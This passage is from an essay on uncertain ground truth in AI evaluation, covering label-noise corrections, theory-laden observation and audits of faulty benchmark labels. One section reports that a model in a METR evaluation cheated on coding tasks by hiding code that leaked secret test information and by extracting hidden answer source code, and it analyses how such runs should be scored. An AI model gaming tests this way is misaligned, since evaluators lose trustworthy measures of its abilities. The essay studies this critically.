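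The same discussion describes the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg's argument that the rule also has trouble when people later discover that their evidence was poor. Suppose the buyer initially thought there was a 10% chance that the shop had a tinted lamp that makes everything look green, and considered this unrelated to the cloth's colour. She glances at the cloth and raises her probability that it is green from 40% to 80%. The shopkeeper then tells her that the lamp is tinted, which should make her less confident that the cloth is green. But if she applied the rule only to "green" and "not green", rigidity requires the chance of a tinted lamp to stay at 10% whether or not the cloth is green. The lamp and the colour are then still unrelated in her probabilities, so learning about the lamp leaves green at 80%.

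She can avoid this by including the lamp among the possibilities from the start. For example, the glance might lead her to these probabilities:

| | Ordinary lamp | Tinted lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 72% | 8% |
| Not green | 8% | 12% |

Green still has 80% in total. But when she learns that the lamp is tinted, only the second column remains, and green falls to 8 out of 20, or 40%, where it was before she looked.

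This repair works, but only because she thought of the lamp and chose four sensible numbers, and the rule helped with neither. So Weisberg's argument seems to show that the rule is more incomplete than wrong. Ordinary conditioning has a similar gap, since it does not specify which sentence to become certain of. The gap is a practical problem for annotators. Yaniv and Foster's students were right far less often than the 95% they were asked for, so annotators who say "80% dog" may also be right much less than 80% of the time.

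### Correcting a score for wrong labels

An evaluator can sometimes do without a probability for each label if she knows how often the labels are wrong overall. Suppose every item is a yes/no question and a share e of the labels is wrong. The model's true accuracy is a, and its errors are independent of the errors in the labels, meaning that it does equally well on correctly and wrongly labelled items. It matches a label in two cases, when both are right and when both are wrong. Its measured accuracy q is therefore

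q = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

This is Reichenbach's formula again, and the second term is the one Lewis forgot. Solving for a gives

a = (q − e) / (1 − 2e).

If 5% of the labels are wrong and the model scores 91%, its true accuracy is 0.86/0.90, or about 95.6%. On 1,000 items, the model would match about 908 of the 950 correct labels and about 2 of the 50 wrong ones. The evaluator can calculate the true accuracy without knowing which 50 labels are wrong.

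A perfect model would score only 95% on this benchmark, because it would disagree with every wrong label. If a model scored 97%, the formula would give an accuracy of 102%. Apart from chance, that could happen only if fewer labels were wrong than she thought or if the errors were not independent.

The correction is only as accurate as the value used for e. If 3% of the labels were wrong instead of 5%, a score of 91% would mean a true accuracy of 93.6%, and if 7% were wrong it would mean 97.7%. At e = 50% the formula is undefined, because the labels are then no better than coin tosses. Questions with more than two possible answers need a different formula, since the model's answer and the label can then both be wrong and still differ.

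The evaluator might estimate e by asking experts to recheck a random sample of the labels. The experts will make mistakes too, but these need not ruin the estimate if she allows for them, so she doesn't need any label to be beyond doubt.

### When the model shares the mistakes

The weakest assumption is that the annotator's and the model's errors are independent. A fox that looks like a dog may mislead both. The model may also have learned from the same annotators to call such animals dogs.

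Let c be the share of items on which the model and the label are both wrong. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so 1 − q = (1 − a) + e − 2c, and

a = q + e − 2c.

With 1,000 items, 50 wrong labels and a score of 91%, the true accuracy depends on how many of the 50 mistakes the model shares:

| Wrong labels that the model matches | True accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96.0% |
| About 2 (independent errors) | 95.6% |
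| 25 | 91.0% |
| 50 | 86.0% |

If the model shares half the mistakes, the uncorrected score is exactly right, and correcting it makes it less accurate. If the model shares all of them, the corrected score is nearly ten points too high.

A model that shares the labels' mistakes can also outscore a more accurate model. Suppose one model is right on 95% of the items and its errors are independent of the labels. It scores 90.5%. A second model is right on only 90% of the items but matches all 50 wrong labels, so it scores 95%.

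Shared mistakes also limit how much one witness's account can support another's. If a smudge on the number plate had made a 3 look like an 8 to both witnesses, their agreement on 8 would have been much weaker evidence. To find out how often a model shares the annotators' mistakes, the evaluator needs to recheck some items by a method not prone to those mistakes, such as a DNA test for the fox.

### A noisy label or a certain proxy?

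Evaluators often have to choose between a fallible judgement of what they want to measure and an exact record of something else. Suppose that half of a model's repairs fix the reported bug. An experienced programmer can read each repair and judge whether it works, but is wrong 10% of the time. Alternatively, a script can run some tests. Suppose the record of which repairs passed is certain, but the test results correctly show whether the bug is gone in only 70% of cases.

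Information theory gives a way to compare them in bits. A record that always matched the target would provide one bit per repair. If a record is wrong about the target with probability e, equally often in both directions, it provides

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits.

This is 0.53 bits for the programmer's verdict (e = 0.1) and 0.12 bits for the test result (e = 0.3). The fallible verdict is therefore about four and a half times as informative as the certain record.

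The formula uses only how often each record is wrong about the target. The test log's certainty helps only by lowering that error rate, and only slightly. If the log were wrong about the test results 5% of the time, it would match the target in 68% of cases instead of 70% and provide 0.10 bits instead of 0.12.

The certain proxy can still be the better choice if the evaluator wants to know what share of the repairs work, and not which ones. Each test result is weak evidence, but she can make up for that by collecting more of them. With these error rates, she would need about four times as many test results as verdicts to get an equally precise estimate. A script can produce four results for less than a programmer charges for one verdict.

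This comparison assumes that half the repairs work, that errors in both directions are equally common, and that errors on different items are unrelated. Most importantly, it assumes that she knows the two error rates. If she thought the programmer was equally likely to be wrong 10% or 40% of the time, she would have to treat a single verdict as having a 25% chance of being wrong, and it would provide only 0.19 bits. That is still more than the test result provides, but most of the advantage is gone.

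The 70% for the tests is no easier to know. Suppose 60% of the repairs pass. If passing matches the target 70% of the time, correcting for wrong labels implies that 75% of the repairs really work. If it matches only 65% of the time, the answer is 83%, and running more tests would not reveal which rate is right. The rate can also change after the evaluator has measured it, for instance if developers train the model on tests of this kind and it learns to pass them without fixing the bug. To measure the rate at all, she has to compare the test results with fallible judgements about whether the bugs are gone.

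## Does theory-laden observation undermine the certainty of labels?

A programmer who judges whether a repair works has to look at the code, describe what she finds and trust the tools she runs it with. Each step relies on beliefs that could be false, which makes her observation theory-laden. Norwood Russell Hanson introduced that term in 1958, and philosophers use it for at least three different claims:

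- People's beliefs affect what they see. Hanson and Thomas Kuhn are the best-known defenders of this claim.
- The words in a report get their meaning partly from a theory, so two people who use the same words may mean different things. Kuhn, Paul Feyerabend and Paul Churchland held versions of this.
- An instrument's reading supports a conclusion only if certain assumptions about the instrument are true. The physicist Pierre Duhem had made this point about fifty years before Hanson.

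If any of these is true of a label, someone could reasonably doubt it, but it might still be right nearly every time. Whether theory-ladenness makes labels untrustworthy depends on which assumptions they rely on and whether anyone can check those assumptions.

### What people see

Hanson asked whether Kepler, who thought that the earth goes round the sun, and Tycho Brahe, who thought that the sun goes round the earth, see the same thing at dawn. Norton (2025), in *The Terminal Obsession*, replies that "see" has two senses. The same light reaches both men's eyes, but they think of it differently, much as two people can look at a house that only one of them recognises as a childhood home. If Hanson meant only this, it would not be much of a threat to labels. A more worrying possibility would be that people's expectations made them report things that were not there.

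In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed 28 Harvard and Radcliffe students five playing cards each, one at a time. Between one and four were trick cards with the colour reversed, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30 milliseconds, and so on up to a full second, until the student had identified it correctly twice in a row.

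On average, the students recognised normal cards at 28 milliseconds and trick cards at 114. They had recognised all the normal cards by 350 milliseconds but still had not recognised about 10% of the trick cards after one second. At least once, 27 of the 28 students reported a trick card as a normal one, for instance by calling a red six of spades the six of hearts. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Half the students said the red spades and clubs were an in-between colour, such as purple.

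Students recognised trick cards faster once they had learned that there were some. They needed 360 milliseconds if a trick card was the first card they saw, 230 if they had already recognised one, and 84 if they had seen two or three. At most half of the trick cards came after two others, so these figures and the overall figure of 114 milliseconds cannot all be simple averages, and the size of the improvement is uncertain.

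Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist seeing what they do not expect. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat their experiment, by Horner and Tung in 2011. The results were mixed and did not fit Bruner and Postman's conclusion.

Kuhn thought such experiments showed that things look different to people with different concepts. Jerry Fodor objected in the 1980s that the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to people who know they are the same length, so much of perception seems to be independent of belief. Churchland answered that perception can change with long training, as when people who wear inverting lenses for many days learn to move around normally. They could both be right, since learning one fact is very different from practicing for weeks.

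In 2016, Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl went further than Fodor. They reviewed many experiments that seemed to show beliefs affecting perception, and argued that none of them established such an effect. One of their reasons was that experimenters had often measured people's judgements or memories instead of what they saw. A student who glimpses the black three of hearts might accurately see a dark, pointed shape and then guess "spade", because dark, pointed shapes on playing cards are usually spades.

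Evaluators do not have to settle this dispute, because they receive only the annotator's report. The label "three of spades" is wrong whether the annotator saw a spade or only inferred one.

### How to check an observer

The physicist Arthur Worthington studied how drops of liquid splash. In 1875, he lit the falling drops with flashes and drew what he saw, a series of symmetrical splashes. When he began to photograph them in 1894, the splashes turned out to be irregular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), which tells this story, adds that he then went back to his old drawings and found some irregular splashes, which he had dismissed as accidents at the time.

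Worthington needed a camera to discover his mistake, but James Chadwick found a way to test observers without seeing any better than they did. Ernest Rutherford's and Hans Pettersson's laboratories were testing whether certain elements gave off charged particles when bombarded with radiation. Their assistants watched a screen for faint flashes. Pettersson's assistants reported flashes from silicon and some other elements, but Rutherford's did not.

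Chadwick, who worked with Rutherford, visited Pettersson's laboratory. Without telling the assistants, he sometimes set the equipment so that no particles could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate as before, so their reports were not evidence of particles. This conclusion doesn't depend on what the assistants really saw, or on whether Rutherford's theory of the atom was better than Pettersson's.

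Astronomers learned to measure an observer's error and correct for it. They timed when a star crossed a line in the telescope. Nevil Maskelyne, the British Astronomer Royal, found that his assistant David Kinnebrook recorded times 0.5 to 0.8 seconds later than his own, and dismissed him. According to Norton, Friedrich Bessel recognised in 1823 that careful observers differ by fairly constant amounts. At first, astronomers could measure only the difference between two observers, so they could not tell who was right. By 1887 they had a machine with artificial stars whose crossing times they could determine, so they could find each person's error and subtract it.

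Evaluators can test annotators in the same ways. If annotators see a model's suggested label before choosing their own, as a way to save time, the suggestion may sway them, particularly when the photograph is unclear. An evaluator could take photographs whose correct labels she has established independently, show some annotators a wrong suggestion and others none, and compare their labels. She should worry most if the suggestions come from the model she is testing, because annotators may copy its mistakes into the labels, and the model will then get credit for repeating them.

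### What the words mean

Feyerabend thought that the meaning of an observation sentence depends on the theories its speaker holds. "Mass", for example, would mean one thing to a follower of Newton and another to a follower of Einstein. Feyerabend concluded that two sufficiently different theories would share no observation statements, so no experiment could decide between them. Sellars had also argued that people need a good deal of general knowledge to make even simple reports, but he did not think this prevented reports from counting against a theory.

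The history of chemistry is a good test of Feyerabend's view. Joseph Priestley believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier came to believe that they combine with oxygen, which Priestley did not believe existed. Priestley taught Lavoisier to test a gas by mixing it with "nitrous air" in a tube over water and measuring how far the water level moved. Priestley took the change to show how much phlogiston the gas contained, and Lavoisier later took it to show how much oxygen. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates, Lavoisier reported the same water levels as Priestley even after he had given up phlogiston. They also gave similar figures for how long a mouse survived in a closed jar.

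Norton calls this move "winding back". If a report uses a term that prejudges the dispute, scientists can go back to an earlier stage of the observation and describe it in words that both sides accept. "The water rose two inches" still relies on assumptions about rulers, but not on any about phlogiston. Norton agrees with Kuhn that no language is neutral between all theories, but he thinks scientists only need words that are neutral between the theories they are comparing. He acknowledges that nobody can wind back if the records of the earlier stage are missing.

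That limit matters for the two datasets from Högberg and colleagues described earlier. Anyone who distrusts the 14 types or the 5 coarser classes of Martian terrain can return to the images. But nobody can tell from the mushroom dataset whether a particular mushroom labelled "poisonous" was known to be poisonous or just not known to be safe. Labelling the doubtful species poisonous was cautious, and perhaps sensible for deciding what to eat. For evaluating a classifier, however, it mixes a claim about mushrooms with a claim about what the writers of a field guide knew.

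The two accuracy figures for Mars, 74% with 14 types and 92% with 5 classes, also show how a change of vocabulary can look like a change in performance. A classifier that mistakes one type for another makes no error if both types fall into the same coarse class. If merging the types explained the whole difference, then 18 of the original 26 points of error, or about two-thirds, would have been confusions of this kind, and the second classifier might be no better than the first. Because the team trained a new classifier on the coarser labels, the two percentages alone are not enough to tell whether it also improved. Grouping the first classifier's answers into the 5 classes and scoring them again would show how much of the difference came from merging the types.

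Sometimes a word in a label has a narrower meaning than readers expect. Högberg and colleagues describe a catalogue of "fresh" impact craters on Mars. A crater counted as fresh only if the collection had one image of the spot without the crater and a later one with it. A recent crater in a place with no earlier image would therefore count as "not fresh". That label is correct under the catalogue's definition, but anyone who took it to mean "old" would be wrong.

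### Criteria that change during grading

Annotators may also change what they mean by a word as they work. Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in 2024, after studying people who graded the output of language models. People need criteria to grade answers, but they often discover their criteria only by grading. For example, someone labeling summaries "accurate" or "inaccurate" may not have considered a summary whose statements are all true but that leaves out the main point. Once she decides how to label one, her later labels may follow a different rule from her earlier ones.

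Drift makes labels inconsistent, but it need not make them worse. A grader who notices on the fortieth summary that omissions matter has learned something about what she wanted to measure. If she stuck to her original rule, her labels would be consistent, but they would measure something she no longer thought was important. She could instead write down the new rule and relabel the first thirty-nine summaries. She could also mix some early summaries, unmarked, into later batches to check whether she still gives them the same labels.

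A verdict on a repeated item can change for another reason. Högberg and colleagues note that a radiologist may judge the same scan differently on two occasions, as well as disagree with other radiologists. The radiologist may have changed the standard for calling a spot suspicious, or may have missed the spot the first time. A written reason for each verdict, or a separate record of what the radiologist saw, would help distinguish these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example, in which a doctor examining a feverish patient could report red spots, symptoms of measles, or measles. If the doctor writes only "measles" and the definition of the disease later changes, nobody can tell whether the patient still qualifies. If the doctor had also recorded the spots, others could use that observation to reassess the diagnosis. People who write explanations of what the parts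 of a neural network do face a similar choice of words.

### What a reading shows

Even a mercury thermometer measures temperature indirectly. People convert the height of its column into a temperature by assuming that mercury expands in a regular way and that the thermometer has had time to warm up. If either assumption is false, the reading may be wrong, even if the person using the thermometer has never thought about it. In that sense, all data from instruments are theory-laden.

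This is a weak reason to distrust thermometers. Without the assumptions, a doctor could not learn anything about a patient from a number in a notebook. A great deal of evidence also supports the assumptions, and most of it is independent of this patient.

Ian Hacking gave a reason to trust instruments even when people are unsure of the theory behind them. Under an electron microscope, small dark bodies appear in blood platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot, and a light microscope that uses fluorescent dye shows a similar pattern in the same places. The two microscopes work on different physical principles, so it would be a strange coincidence if both produced the same false pattern. The bodies are therefore probably in the platelets. The agreement of two witnesses to a number plate was good evidence for the same reason, and Hacking's argument has the same weakness. If preparing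 the platelets had created the dark bodies, both microscopes would show them.

In 1988, James Bogen and James Woodward distinguished data from phenomena. Data are the records an experiment produces, such as a set of thermometer readings from melting lead. A phenomenon is the stable fact that scientists infer from them, such as lead's melting point of about 327.5 °C. Theories usually explain phenomena rather than data, because each reading also depends on many local causes. When Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerves, his figures depended on the position of the electrodes, the condition of the nerve, and even whether his teacher A. V. Hill was walking heavily on the stairs outside.

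Test results on AI systems are data in this sense. Whether one repair is logged as PASS may depend on how busy the computer was, or on which of several possible answers the model happened to produce. The evaluator is interested in a phenomenon, such as how often the model fixes bugs of a certain kind. She can be fairly sure of that without being sure of any single result, if the local causes vary between runs and tend to cancel out. But if the script always tests an old copy of the program, the same error affects every run, and averaging will not remove it.

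Errors in processing the data can have this effect too. Högberg and colleagues cite a study of open collections of MRI scans whose makers had processed the images without documenting how. The processing made the researchers' task artificially easy, and a model's performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans. The researchers had wrongly assumed that the data were like the scans a hospital would produce, and this mattered for what they were trying to measure.

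### Assuming the theory under test

A more serious worry is that scientists might have to assume a theory to collect the evidence for it. Often this isn't viciously circular. Robert Millikan, for example, measured the charge on tiny drops of oil to find out whether electric charge comes in equal units. He planned the experiment and described the results in terms of such units. This assumption affected what he looked for, but as Woodward points out, the drops could still have turned out to have charges that fitted no common unit.

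Millikan came closer to circularity when he decided which drops to count. On 16 April 1912, he recorded a drop, was satisfied with the experiment and wrote "Publish" beside the data. Later he calculated the charge, found that it disagreed with his other results and wrote "Won't work". He never published the drop or explained why he had left it out. If he had done this with every drop that disagreed, his data would have agreed with his theory whether or not the theory was true. An evaluator would make the same mistake if she deleted labels as faulty just because a strong model disagreed with them. The model's score would go up even if all the deleted labels were right.

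The sociologist Harry Collins thought that another kind of circularity is hard to avoid when scientists look for something new. His main example was Joseph Weber, who claimed around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that Einstein's theory predicts. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. To know whether a detector worked, physicists had to know whether there were waves for it to find, but they needed a working detector to know that. Collins called this the experimenters' regress, and argued that social factors had to end the dispute because the evidence alone could not.

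Allan Franklin replied that Weber's critics had good reasons for rejecting his results that did not depend on whether gravitational waves existed. They fed artificial pulses of energy into the detectors to test whether the equipment and analysis would pick them up, and Weber's preferred analysis did worse than theirs. Weber had also reported signals that seemed to reach two distant detectors at the same moment, but he had misunderstood the clocks, and the recordings were actually four hours apart.

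Collins could answer that an artificial pulse shows only that a detector responds to artificial pulses, and that physicists still have to assume a real wave would affect it in much the same way. This is true, but they can examine that assumption, and Weber had no defence against the four-hour error. The regress therefore seems to show that calibration can be doubted, not that it is worthless. The same holds for the evaluator who tried her script on fifty broken programs. The fifty FAILs are good evidence only if those programs resemble the ones the model will produce. A program that crashes at once is a poor stand-in for one that works on every date except 29 February.

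Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015 with two instruments, in Washington state and Louisiana. They use models based on Einstein's theory to infer the properties of colliding black holes from the signals, so they cannot simply cite those properties as evidence for the models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some of the checks they use instead. They subtract the predicted signal from the data and see whether the remainder looks like noise. They also estimate the black holes' properties separately from the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal. If the theory were badly wrong, the two estimates might well disagree.

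These cases suggest that using the theory under test as an assumption is usually harmless if the result could still have gone against the theory. Otherwise, the result is no evidence for the theory, even if every reading is accurate.

### How to count a run in which the model cheats

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates this by giving a model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

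GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which for METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same software. The model's time horizon depended enormously on how METR counted these runs:

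| Cheating runs count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The transcripts and scores record what the model typed and whether its submissions passed the tests. Classifying a run as cheating takes some interpretation, and METR could be wrong about a particular run or miss a well-hidden exploit. But whether the model read the hidden source code is a question of fact. METR decided only how to score a run after classifying it.

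Each way of scoring runs in which a model cheated assumes something about how it would have done without cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Counting the four as failures gives a success rate of 30% and assumes that the model would have solved none of them honestly. Counting them as successes gives 70% and assumes that it would have solved all four. Leaving them out gives 50% and assumes that it would have solved half, as it did with the others, which is doubtful if models tend to cheat on tasks they find hard. In METR's case, leaving out the cheating runs also removed all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, which helps to explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

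The choice of method depends on what the number is for. A company that wants to know how often the model will do a job within the rules should count cheating as failure, and it needs no assumption about what the model might have done instead. For someone worried about what the model could do if it tried, the usual rule of counting cheating as failure may give too low a figure. METR was mainly interested in capabilities, and it regards none of the three numbers as a robust measurement of them.

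METR could replace some of this decision with more observation. It could close the loopholes and rerun the same tasks, although the model might find new loopholes. METR also notes that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a clearer instruction might increase the number of honest attempts to count.

METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing systems. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The other scores are the kind of independent evidence that Hacking recommended, if the model did not cheat on those tests too. The trend is weaker support. Measuring a new model is useful partly because it could reveal a departure from the trend, and an evaluator who expects the trend to continue may dismiss a surprising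 result too quickly, as Millikan did with his drop.

### Constructed labels can be wrong

Högberg and colleagues would say that METR constructed its ground truth, as everyone does. Cases like this one support them, because another scoring rule would have produced a very different number from the same transcripts. Högberg and colleagues also reject the idea that experts record what is there as neutrally as a sensor, because experts disagree with each other and with their own earlier verdicts.

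Disagreement between annotators is stronger evidence that labels are constructed in some cases than in others. If two annotators disagree about whether a joke is offensive, perhaps neither is mistaken, because they come from different places and the joke offends people in only one of them. A majority vote would then hide a real difference between groups. But if two radiologists disagree about whether a tumour is malignant, at least one of them is wrong. Their disagreement shows that experts are fallible, but it gives no reason to think that the tumour's malignancy depends on their judgement.

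*Discipline and Label* takes the stronger view that ground truth does not exist apart from the minds of developers and annotators. It also reports that annotators seldom get a chance to question the categories they have to apply. This is a good criticism of how companies produce labels, but it is easiest to understand if an annotator can notice that a category does not fit the item she is labeling. If the customer's choice of categories were enough to make a label correct, she could object only to the customer's taste.

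Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results. Physicists do something similar when they vary an assumption and widen their error bars to cover the effect. If one model beats another under every reasonable set of labels, the ranking does not depend on which set the evaluator chose. If the ranking changes, she needs to report which labels she used and why. But all the sets could contain the same mistake. When Chadwick blocked the particles, Pettersson's assistants still reported flashes on a dark screen, and sorting their reports into two classes or fourteen would not have corrected the error.

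## How often are benchmark labels wrong, and what does it cost to make them certain?

Chadwick could test Pettersson's assistants because he knew when no particles could reach the screen. People who audit a benchmark rarely know the right answers in advance, so they work through the questions again, or ask experts to, and compare the results with the labels. The error rate they find depends on which questions they check. If they check a random sample, the share of faulty labels is an estimate of the error rate for the whole benchmark. If they check only questions that already looked suspicious, that share will usually overstate the error rate among the rest.

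### What auditors have found

In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues found label errors throughout ten widely used test sets and showed that even a small share of wrong labels can change how models rank. In MMLU-Redux, Aryo Gema and colleagues found label errors in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and concluded that the errors were common enough to change model rankings.

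More recent audits have examined GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Joshua Vendrow and colleagues published a corrected version, GSM8K-Platinum, in 2025. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) puts the original's error rate at about 5%, but also reports that the corrections marked as invalid 88 of the 997 questions it used, which is 8.8%. A Stanford AI Lab summary gives the rate as 5%, or 88 questions, but those figures can't both be right for a set of 997.

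Vendrow and colleagues counted a question as invalid if it was ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the key. Truong and colleagues also counted faults in the program that compares a model's answer with the key. They checked the first 100 questions of GSM8K, as run on a public evaluation platform called HELM, and judged about 30 invalid. By their percentages, one of the 30 was ambiguous, one had a wrong key and 28 had grading faults. In one problem, the key correctly gave a total of 7 dollars, but the program accepted "$7" and marked "$7.00" wrong. A better grading program could avoid most of these faults with the same labels.

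SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks like the one with the calendar program, taken from open-source projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the program as it was before the repair, and has to change the program so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one set of tests failed unless the new code had a function named "get_annotation", which the description did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from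 a repair that had fixed three.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27% of the public tasks), while engineers, five to a task, identified 249 (34%). OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation. A forum post, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, had already reported an audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is lower than both of OpenAI's figures, but OpenAI also counted tasks as broken if their tests were too easy to pass.

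The largest correction was to FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty (*Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). In May 2026, it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third (notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). It released a corrected version in June, and the changelog lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). Since 338 problems remain, there must have been 350 before, so 147 of 350, or 42%, were corrected or removed. That is six times the original estimate, though some of the corrected faults may not have been fatal.

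The rates are easier to compare as shares of each whole benchmark:

| Benchmark | Items reviewed | Faulty among those | Faulty in the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | 59% | at least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 that a filter flagged | 70% (agents) or 87% (engineers) | at least 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | the whole set | 42% | 42% |

The figures marked "at least" count every unreviewed task as sound. For SWE-bench Verified, this probably misses few tests that are too strict, since o3 regularly passed the 362 unreviewed tasks. Those passes are little evidence about whether any tests are too lax, because a model passes lax tests easily.

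Label errors do not always change which model looks best. Suppose that 10% of the answers in a maths key are wrong and no model ever gives the same wrong answer as the key. A model that is right 90% of the time then scores 81%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 54%, so both lose a tenth of their score and keep their order. Something like this may have happened with FrontierMath. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. On GSM8K, by contrast, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after revision, according to Truong and colleagues. The faults must therefore have lowered some models' scores more than others. For instance, a grading program that rejects "$7.00" lowers the scores only of models that write prices that way.

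### How wrong answers show up as patterns

Rechecking every label is expensive, so auditors try to find the likely errors first. They have borrowed methods from educational testing, where developers try out questions on a sample of people before using them. *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one warning sign that a question is faulty, which is that people who do well on the rest of the test do no better on it than others, or do worse.

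Truong and colleagues derive this sign from an assumption. Evaluators usually report a model's average score, as if it captured everything the benchmark can reveal about the model's ability. If it does, and if a model's results on different questions are otherwise independent, then each model has a single ability θ, each question has a difficulty z, and

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z)).

A strong model with θ = 2 answers a question of difficulty 0 correctly 88% of the time, and a weak model with θ = −1 does so 27% of the time. The strong model is also more likely than the weak one to answer any other question correctly, so across many models, results on any two questions should be positively correlated. If the question has two options and the answer key marks the wrong one as correct, a model gets the point only when it makes a mistake. The strong model then gets the point 12% of the time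 and the weak model 73%, so results on this question are negatively correlated with results on the others.

Truong and colleagues used this to pick out 50 suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, and people with relevant expertise checked most of them. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical questions, for example, and a native speaker reviewed a Thai exam. In the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 questions (84%) were faulty. This shows that the method saves reviewers time, but not that 84% of any benchmark is faulty.

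Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied a more flexible formula to 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. In their version, the probability that a model matches the label is

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A very weak model matches the label with probability c, and an arbitrarily strong one with probability d. For a sound question, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fit the formula to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and compare the two fits. For example, with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.5, the first curve rises from 56% at θ = −1 to 94% at θ = 1, while the second falls from 44% to 6%. If the falling curve fits better, stronger models match the label less often, which makes the question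 suspect.

The falling curve fitted better for 874 of the 19,164 questions that could be analysed this way. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% of the labels were wrong, excluding questions with no clear best answer. A much simpler method, ranking questions by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the label, reached 91.5%, so most of the useful evidence is in those models' disagreement.

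These percentages depend on another model's classifications. The 20,000 questions were too many to re-examine by hand, so Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 weigh the judgements of several strong models and classify each label as correct, wrong or subjective. GPT-5.4 might share a mistake with the strong models whose disagreement made a question look suspicious. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models made almost no difference, but that doesn't rule out shared mistakes. When Land and Bikel checked the top questions themselves, they found that GPT-5.4 caught many real faults but sometimes classified a label as correct when they considered it subjective.

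The assumption of a single ability can also fail. One of the sets that Truong and colleagues used combines chemistry, econometrics, computer security, abstract algebra and US foreign policy. Models trained mainly on science might score well overall but do badly on foreign policy, which would make sound foreign policy questions look faulty. A hard question with a tempting wrong answer can also look faulty, because weak models sometimes guess correctly while stronger ones reason plausibly to the wrong option. Land and Bikel point out that one cannot tell this case from a wrong label from the results alone, so they treat flagged questions as a list for review and not as corrections.

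The opposite failure, missing a faulty label, is common. GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the 874 flagged questions to be wrong or subjective (about 710), along with 3% of the over 18,000 others (roughly 550). The flagging therefore missed around four in ten of the faulty questions. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) reports a similar limit for a different method, which adds noise to the questions and measures how a model's answers change. Judged against the expert verdicts of MMLU-Redux, this method found faulty questions more often than random checking would, but it missed too many to serve as a complete search.

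A mistake that every model shares is especially hard to find this way. If all the models give the same wrong answer as the key, they are all marked correct, which leaves no pattern to notice. Using a wider variety of models helps, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

### Gaining from the key's mistakes

A model that shares the answer key's mistakes gets credit for wrong answers. Land and Bikel found a likely case among reward models, which developers train to score other models' answers. Benchmarks for reward models present two or more answers to the same request, with a label for the better one. Some of these labels are plainly wrong. In one example, the answer labelled as better claimed that Japanese women are expected to lead business meetings, while the other discussed hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality.

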